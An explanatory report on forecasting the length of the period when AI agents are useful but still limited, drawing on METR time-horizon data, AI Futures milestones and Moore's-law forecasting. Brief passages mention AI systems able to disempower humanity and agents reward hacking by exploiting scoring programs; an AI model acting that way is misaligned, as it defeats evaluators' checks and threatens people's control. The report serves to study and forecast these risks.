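# How long a window of useful but limited AI agents should forecasters expect

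## What is the window, and how is its length calculated?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, without a person directing each step. Agents already do a good deal of skilled work, especially in software, but they still fall short of the best human researchers and professionals. The window is this intermediate period, which opens when agents become useful for substantial work and closes when they are no longer limited relative to human experts. Its length depends on how fast agents improve and on which levels of ability forecasters choose to mark its start (the opening threshold) and its end (the closing threshold).

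"Useful" here means that giving an agent a piece of skilled work saves time or money even after a person has checked the result. "Limited" means that an employer free to choose would still pick a good human expert for some of the work. An agent can be both, as agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, describes where coding agents speed up the company's research and where they remain uneven. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They failed about 75% of the time on complex code for inference, which means running a finished model. They finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

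Agents also do poorly at designing evaluations, the tests that measure what an AI system can do. METR, a nonprofit that runs such tests, asked models to invent new ones, and its own researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. But METR rates some newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at this job, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

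Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved human intervention. Yet the company estimated that its agents were by then doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did.

### Why the length matters

An automated AI researcher could also do safety research, as OpenAI pointed out in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). So during the window, laboratories can use large amounts of machine labour to make later systems safe, while people can still judge the work. A window twice as long would allow at least twice as much of this labour, and probably more, because the agents improve over time.

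The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the most valuable part of this period the "sweet spot", a range of AI ability between two thresholds. Above the lower one, AI systems can radically improve how humanity handles AI risk, if developers manage to draw that ability out of them. They can help people make AI safe, judge how dangerous a new system is, and hold back from building systems that are too dangerous. The upper threshold is the point beyond which the systems could disempower humanity despite the precautions in place.

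Carlsmith's reasoning depends on two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI labour makes AI more capable, and the more capable AI supplies better labour for the next round. In the safety loop, safe AI labour goes into safety work, which lets people use the next, more capable systems safely. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it, and the sweet spot is where AI labour can contribute most to this at tolerable risk.

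He doubts that the window will last, and he is not sure that it exists. AI systems able to help this much might already be able to take over, which would leave no window at all. If there is a window, AI may advance through it too quickly for anyone to make use of it. Even with enough time, developers may fail to get good safety work out of the systems they have. A forecast of the window's length helps only with the worry about speed.

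The sweet spot and the window overlap, but they can end at different times. Better security and monitoring raise the upper edge of the sweet spot, so a careful society could stay inside it with systems that would endanger a less careful one. The window's closing threshold doesn't depend on precautions, because it only compares agents with experts. An agent that was superb at breaking into computers but mediocre at research might end the sweet spot while the window was still open. The window could also close first, if people kept very capable systems under tight enough control.

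Carlsmith also argues that if society can sustain only a limited delay, a month's deliberate slowdown inside the sweet spot would help more than a month before it, because AI labour can be used during that time. He concedes that the amount of delay available may not be fixed, since early restraint could make later restraint easier. A developer who races towards dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment also gives others good reason to doubt that promise.

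For workers, the window is the period when agents do parts of many jobs and people do the rest. Most jobs are not made up of well-specified tasks, as METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They involve other people, and no program can score the results. Someone starting a three-year professional course now would want to know whether that division of labour will outlast the course.

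Legislatures face a similar problem. The European Union's AI Act took a little over three years from proposal, in April 2021, to entry into force, in August 2024. If a parliament began work on a similar law when a two-year window opened, the window would close before the law took effect. A six-year window would leave time to pass the law, see how it worked and amend it. Expecting a shorter window therefore strengthens the case for emergency measures over ordinary legislation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass the best human researchers soon and judge that companies are not on track to align such a system, or make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They therefore call for an urgent pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development.

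### Three places where the window could close

Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. The group uses a sequence of milestones, three of which are natural candidates for the closing threshold.

The lowest is the Automated Coder, or AC. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives an earlier, more exact definition. An AI is an AC if a present-day AI project could replace all its human coders with it, using 5% of the project's computing power, and go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. That bar is lower than it may sound, because the human coders in the comparison work without AI tools.

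The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes next. A company would rather have a SAR and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. Beyond coding ability, a SAR has "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. In the 2025 model, a SAR must qualify as an AC and match the taste of the top human researcher on 1% of the company's computing power.

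Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 2025 model again uses a thought experiment to define this more precisely. A system qualifies if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not automate all of these jobs at once, since there may not be enough chips, but it must be able to automate any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

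Each threshold gives a different window. If the AC marks the end, the window ends while people still choose every experiment, and OpenAI's agents could end it without learning to design a good evaluation. If the SAR marks the end, AI research no longer needs people by then, though law firms and hospitals may well still need them. Only TED-AI ends the window for nearly all desk work. A SAR counts as an AC by definition, so the SAR window can't be shorter than the AC window.

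The time between thresholds could be short or long. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that less than a year would separate the AC from superintelligence, a milestone well beyond TED-AI, and a 60% chance that less than three years would. By November 2026 the group thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027, and its members put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. If they are right, the choice of threshold matters rather little, but if progress is slower it could change the window's length by years.

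The window's opening also needs a threshold. OpenAI's threshold is the "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company judged in September 2026 that it had reached this level, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By these thresholds, the window would last eighteen months, though the closing date is the company's untested target.

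### Released models and models inside laboratories

AI companies use new models themselves before they sell them, so there are two windows. The internal window opens and closes first, and the public window, for released models, follows after a lag. While the lag stays constant, the two windows have the same length, and outsiders learn late that the internal one has closed. If a company starts to hold back its strongest systems, the lag grows, and the public window can stay open long after the company's internal agents have surpassed its staff.

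Which window to forecast depends on the purpose. For most jobs, the window for released models matters, because those are the models employers can buy. For safety research at the leading companies, and for the question of when AI begins to drive its own development, the inner window matters, but it is much harder to observe. METR publishes its regular measurements only for public models, and warns readers not to treat those measurements as a complete record of the most capable models.

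METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on privileged access to Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and estimates that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders should use the estimate, but they cannot reconstruct how METR reached it.

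### From a trend to a duration

To convert thresholds into months, a forecaster needs a measure that rises as agents improve. The usual choice is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured as the working time a human expert needs, and the prediction comes from a curve fitted to test results.

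Growth is usually expressed as a doubling time, the calendar time that a quantity takes to double. METR's older estimate of the time horizon's doubling time was seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* converts to roughly threefold growth a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put it at 3.6 months. At the older pace, a year contains 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7, doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3. At the newer pace, a year contains 3.3 doublings, so the horizon grows tenfold.

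Growth like this is easiest to read on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 1 hour to 2 hours covers the same distance as the step from 100 hours to 200, and a quantity with a steady doubling time appears as a straight line. The base-2 logarithm of a number, written log2, is the number of doublings it takes to reach that number from 1, so log2(8) is 3.

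The formula for the window follows in a few lines. Suppose the horizon stands at its opening value on day one and doubles at a steady pace. After a time t it has gone through t ÷ doubling time doublings, so that

horizon after time t = opening horizon × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

The window closes when the left-hand side reaches the closing horizon. Call the time this takes the length. Dividing both sides by the opening horizon gives

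closing horizon ÷ opening horizon = 2^(length ÷ doubling time)

Taking log2 of both sides brings the exponent down, and multiplying by the doubling time leaves the length on its own:

length = doubling time × log2(closing horizon ÷ opening horizon)

Suppose, for example, that the window opens when agents reach a horizon of one hour. It could close at a work-year of 2,000 hours (fifty 40-hour weeks), at a work-month of 167 hours (a twelfth of that), or at a much more demanding hundred work-years. Kokotajlo raised a range about this wide in December 2025, when he wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough for an AC or whether it would take a horizon of 100 years.

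| Closing horizon | Doublings from 1 hour | Length if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Length if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 7.4 | about 27 months | about 52 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | about 40 months | about 77 months |
| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 17.6 | about 63 months | about 123 months |

The calculated windows range from a little over two years to a little over ten. Their length is proportional to the doubling time, so going from 3.6 months to 7 nearly doubles every entry. The closing horizon has a smaller effect because it enters through its logarithm. Raising it twelvefold, from a work-month to a work-year, adds 13 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower. An error of that size in the closing horizon is easy to make, but it changes the window by only a year or two.

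A longer opening horizon shortens the window. If agents became useful only at eight hours rather than one, the window is three doublings shorter, which is 11 or 21 months depending on the doubling time. The formula gives the time remaining if today's horizon replaces the opening one.

The same derivation works for measures other than time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, because they are much less unsure what uplift an AC would provide than what time horizon it would have. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity they expect to double is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the AC threshold. On those guesses, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and puts the AC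 21 months away.

Whichever measure a forecaster picks, the calculation assumes that the doubling time is steady, that the threshold at which the window closes is known, and that the measure tracks real work. There are reasons to doubt each assumption.

The doubling time may not be steady, because some doublings are easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The example above starts at one hour, beyond this range, but its doubling time may still be affected. If the estimate relies heavily on the years when models were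 crossing that range, the calculated window would be too short. Doubling times might also shrink as AI speeds up its own development, in which case the calculated window would be too long.

The AI Futures forecasters say they do not know which time horizon marks the threshold for an AC, or whether any finite one does. Part of the difficulty is what a time horizon means. On the most natural reading, a horizon of X hours means that it is better to hire a person for coding tasks much longer than X and to use the AI for much shorter ones. An AI that beat people at coding tasks of every length would then have no finite horizon. But steady doubling produces a finite horizon at every date, so on this reading the formula returns an infinite window. A forecaster can either use a finite stand-in, as the table does with its work-month and work-year, or assume that the doublings get faster.

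Time horizons correspond only loosely to real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in a day than to what someone who knows the project could do. Pay is also a poor guide to what agents can do. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a task's value and a model's chance of completing it on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs with prices attached.

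Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. METR has found similar exponential trends across domains, so the same formula can convert this gap into a delay. If horizons for both kinds of work double every 3.6 months, agents will reach any given horizon in visual computer use about 19 to 24 months after they reach it in software. With a doubling time of seven months, the delay is three to four years.

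## How is the ability of AI agents measured, and how fast is it rising?

To calculate the window's length, a forecaster needs agents' current time horizon and its doubling time. Both numbers come mostly from METR, which times people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and works out how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

### Measuring a time horizon

METR first hires people who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. A program then scores the result as a pass or a fail. The tasks take people anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Fithian's example of a four-minute task is looking up a fact on Google. A task of several hours might involve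 debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR ignores failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. About four people typically attempt each task, but Fithian notes that 29% of tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

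METR then connects each AI model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and lets it act over many steps. The resulting agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct the scores where necessary.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

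odds of success = (h ÷ task length)^slope

Here h is the 50% horizon, because the odds of success on a task of length h are 1, an even chance. The slope describes how quickly success drops as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the h and slope that make the agent's passes and failures most likely.

Suppose that an imaginary agent attempts three tasks ten times each:

| Human time for the task | Successes in 10 attempts | Odds of success |
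|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 1/4 |

Each time the task length quadruples, the odds of success fall to a quarter, so the slope is 1. A curve with an h of two hours passes exactly through all three results. This agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. The curve also gives predictions for untested lengths. On a one-hour task, for example, the odds would be 2, or a 67% chance of success.

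Two agents with the same 50% horizon, h, can have very different 80% horizons. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/slope). The imaginary agent's 80% horizon would be an hour if its slope were 2, and seven and a half minutes if its slope were 0.5.

To see how much a result depends on which tasks and attempts happened to be included, METR repeats the fit on many random resamples of them. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting estimates.

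### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human two hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks rather than a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

An agent that succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks can also be much more reliable on some of them than on others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could safely give them to GPT-5, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

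Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR cannot measure horizons at that level. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

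Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that agents can take over. An agent might need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Horizons can be very short for tasks away from the computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee is about two minutes, according to the same METR note.

Very long horizons are hard even to interpret. Most projects that last months involve working with other people, but METR's suite at the time of the note contained no tasks with back-and-forth between agent and human. A three-year horizon could describe an agent that can do a three-year project with a manager's normal feedback, or one that can do it with no feedback. The difference matters for the window because the first agent is still limited by its need for a good manager.

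### From seven months to 3.6

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its original suite had 170 tasks, only 14 of which would take people eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take eight hours or more.

On the new suite, the doubling time since 2019 is still 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old results for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (confidence interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), but the two intervals overlap a good deal. The drop came mostly from the choice of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper.

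The choice of starting year matters even more. Counting only from 2024, METR estimated a doubling time of 109 days on the old task suite and 89 days on the new one. Statistical tests are needed to tell whether the trend really changed speed around then.

Within months the new suite was too easy as well. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because the suite has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, so METR had almost no tasks left that could show the limit of the model's ability. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

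On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a second-generation suite, TH2, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is shorter than the older suite's figure for the period since 2023 but longer than its figure for the period since 2024. These results therefore support the fast pace METR had already seen in January, but are not evidence of a further speed-up.

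Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times in the new task suite are estimates. The table below compares this figure with earlier ones.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
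| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours |
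| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | none reported |

The first four rows are the January estimates for Time Horizon 1.1, from before METR fixed a modelling mistake in March. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The intervals are wide enough to change a forecast of when the window will close. The top of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a forecaster who starts from the bottom would expect the window to close 13 months later than one who starts from the top. If a working week is the right figure for GPT-6 Astra, agents are a little over two doublings from a work-month, which would take seven to eight months at the same rate.

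### The November tests of judgment

Companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train agents, rewarding a model for successful attempts. This works best when a program can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. METR's scoring also depends largely on automatic checks, so the time horizons it reports could rise quickly while agents' judgment improves more slowly.

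For this reason, the November update included tests of judgment. In one, the evaluation-design test, METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful but rated Claude Opus 5.5 borderline above their bar. These results can both be true if the bar is lower than the standard for a finished evaluation. Faisal puts the first result more mildly, saying only that no design was good enough for METR to use.

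In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This complements the first test, since a researcher has to recognise bad arguments as well as come up with good ideas.

There are too few of these tasks to establish a trend. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. The evaluation-design results show improvement over a year, but nobody can convert a change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" into a doubling time. The lack of a trend matters most to forecasters who end the window with a Superhuman AI Researcher, because that milestone is defined partly by research taste, while an Automated Coder could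 arrive without it.

### How well do the estimates hold up?

The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same because the ratio between any two models' horizons would not change.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times could change the results. The pseudonymous author, who used AI to write nearly all the code, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of the window at the current pace.

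Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, because a person giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. But noise in the human times causes an error in the other direction. METR estimates that four-fifths of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so the tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

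An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would also change the measured doubling time. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert, the newest agents' measured horizons would be too low, and true growth would be faster than measured. Experts' guesses about task length could cause an error in either direction. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that systematic errors in the estimates for the rest could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

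The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time would be a problem even if every human time were exact. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian replaced this assumption with a spline, a flexible curve whose shape comes from the data, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. Outside the flat stretch, the spline was close to a straight line. It also did better than the straight-line version at predicting results that Fithian had left out of the fitting.

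The best models crossed this flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, GPT-4o about five minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet an hour. Doubling times measured from 2023 or 2024 therefore probably overstate how fast ability grew at first. But the flat stretch cannot explain the later growth. Models went from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to a 40-hour week in under 21 months. That is 5.3 doublings, or one every four months or less. This check is rough because it compares results from two task suites and the 40-hour figure has no uncertainty interval, but it suggests that progress on longer tasks has been fast too.

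METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. The model had done very well on a handful of tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and removing those tasks accounted for nearly all the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so the drop may simply show how much a few tasks can change the horizon.

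The shape of the curve can also cause a better record to produce a lower 50% horizon. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, so it extended further into long tasks. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

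The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to anyone who needs reliable agents, but it is less certain. Several of METR's alternative curves raise it, by as much as 100% for recent models. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues instead that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty.

*WeirdML time horizons* measures time horizons on a separate set of machine-learning problems and finds a similar doubling time of about five months. Language models guessed how long humans would need, and the author's own estimates for three tasks suggest that the guesses are too long, especially for high scores. An error that grows with the score would make progress look faster than it is, so this result is only modest support for METR's trend.

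### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Forecasters can use it to avoid depending on one suite of tasks.

The index relies on item-response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use to compare candidates who took different tests. Each model has an unknown ability and each benchmark an unknown difficulty. A model's expected score rises with its ability relative to the benchmark's difficulty, along an S-shaped curve like METR's. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. If models A and B took one test and models B and C took another, B's results put A and C on the same scale. When the best models get nearly everything right on one benchmark, the index can use a harder one to measure them.

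METR's method can be seen as a version of the same approach that uses human time to set the scale. The ECI is not tied to human time, so it can include benchmarks that nobody has timed people on, but this also makes its scores harder to interpret, as Fithian points out. A model that gains ten points has improved, but the points do not convert directly into hours of work, and there is no natural scale of capability for determining whether a ten-point gain now is as large an improvement as one two years ago.

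A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee good office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify this gap by comparing METR-style horizons, estimated from ECI scores, with figures on real use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal reports those internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

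These ratios are uncertain. METR did not measure the converted horizons, which are for 80% success, where its own estimates are least certain. Some real assignments may also be impossible, and if more than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% success. Still, there is good reason to think the gap exists, because OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

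The gap's effect on the window depends on whether the gap is growing. If it stayed constant at a ratio of 33, or five doublings, real work would lag about 18 months behind the benchmark at the current pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, horizons for real work will take longer to double than METR's 3.6 months, and the window will be proportionally longer.

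## How accurate have Moore's-law forecasts been for other technologies?

The window's calculated length depends on agents continuing to improve at a steady pace. Many other technologies, most famously computer chips, have much longer records than AI agents, so researchers can check how often steady trends continued and how wrong forecasts were when those trends changed.

### Moore's forecast for chips

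*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) forecast how many components, such as transistors, manufacturers would put on a single chip. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, based the forecast on cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but beyond some point so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. This number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975.

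Moore had little evidence for the thousandfold increase he projected. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) quotes his later recollection that he "blindly extrapolated" the trend. But he was right, and in 1975, by then at Intel, he reported that the industry had achieved the increase.

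In the same talk he lowered his forecast. According to WikiChip, he thought the number of components might be doubling only every two years by about 1980. This was partly because his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. Doubling every year from 1975 would have produced another thousandfold increase by 1985, while doubling every two years would have taken until 1995.

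Transistor counts have since kept roughly to the two-year pace. An Intel Pentium had nearly 5 million transistors in 1995, and each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor has 104 billion. That is 14.3 doublings in 29 years, though some of the growth comes from larger chips rather than smaller transistors.

Growth in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, slowed much earlier. Moore argued in 1965 that heat would not be a serious obstacle, because smaller components could run faster on the same power per unit of area. That relationship broke down in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage as they shrank the transistors. Faster chips became too hot, so clock speeds have risen only slowly since. Cost per transistor kept falling quickly for several more years, then fell more slowly in the 2010s. Industry analysts disagree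 about whether it stopped falling.

Moore's law ended around 2005 if measured by the speed of a single processor, but it has hardly ended at all if measured by transistor counts. Similarly, progress in agents' time horizons and in their research judgment could slow at different times.

Chips are also unusual because the forecast influenced the outcome. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, since engineers treated the next doubling as a target they had to meet. That probably made progress more regular than it would be in an industry with no shared timetable.

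### A trend with permanent shocks

Judging how far to trust this kind of forecast in general requires evidence from more than one technology. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a generalised version of Moore's law on 53 technologies. Under this hypothesis, each technology's cost falls by its own constant percentage each year.

They use the natural logarithm of cost, because a constant percentage fall then becomes a straight line. Real costs wander away from the line, and a forecaster has to decide what happens next. If the departures are temporary, the cost returns to the old line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that departures are permanent:

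log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The drift is the steady yearly change, and the shock is a random amount that averages zero. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected this year, the best forecast of their price under this model is also 20% higher for every later year. The typical size of a shock (its standard deviation) is the technology's volatility, K.

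To estimate the drift, a forecaster averages the last m yearly changes in log cost. The years in between cancel out, so this is just the latest log cost minus the log cost m years ago, divided by m. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest log cost plus τ times the estimated drift. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

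Future shocks would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. Each shock has a variance (average squared size) of K², so the sum of τ shocks has a variance of τK². The typical size of that sum grows only with the square root of τ, because good and bad shocks partly cancel.

A misjudged drift does more damage at long range, because the same mistake recurs every year. The estimate is an average over m past shocks, which gives it a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the mistake by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the contribution is τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, and the two variances simply add up:

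variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks add more to the forecast error than the misjudged drift does when the forecast horizon, τ, is shorter than the m years of past changes used to estimate the drift. The two contribute equally when τ equals m, and the misjudged drift contributes more at longer horizons.

Suppose a forecaster has data on six yearly changes and wants to forecast three years ahead. Then τ + τ²/m = 3 + 9/6 = 4.5, and the typical error is its square root, about 2.1 times one year's volatility. Knowing the drift perfectly would lower the error only to about 1.7 times.

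In practice the forecaster must also estimate the volatility from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the variance by (m−1)/(m−3), which is 5/3 when m is 6. The typical error then rises to 2.7 times the estimated volatility. The errors also follow Student's t distribution, in which large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

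Farmer and Lafond tested these formulas with hindcasts. They took each technology back to a past year, forecast its later costs using only the previous five yearly changes in cost, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The technologies included transistors, DNA sequencing, wind turbines, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

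These errors can't be compared directly, because they should be larger for longer forecasts and more volatile technologies. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the square root of τ + τ²/m, where τ is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of past annual changes used to fit the model. If the model is right, the scaled errors for a two-year forecast of transistors and a ten-year forecast of beer follow the same distribution.

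The errors grew with time much as the formula implied, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. This seems to be because shocks are correlated, so a good year tends to follow a good year. Correlated shocks cancel less over the years ahead, and they make a lucky run in the recent past look more like a fast underlying trend. To correct for this, Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next.

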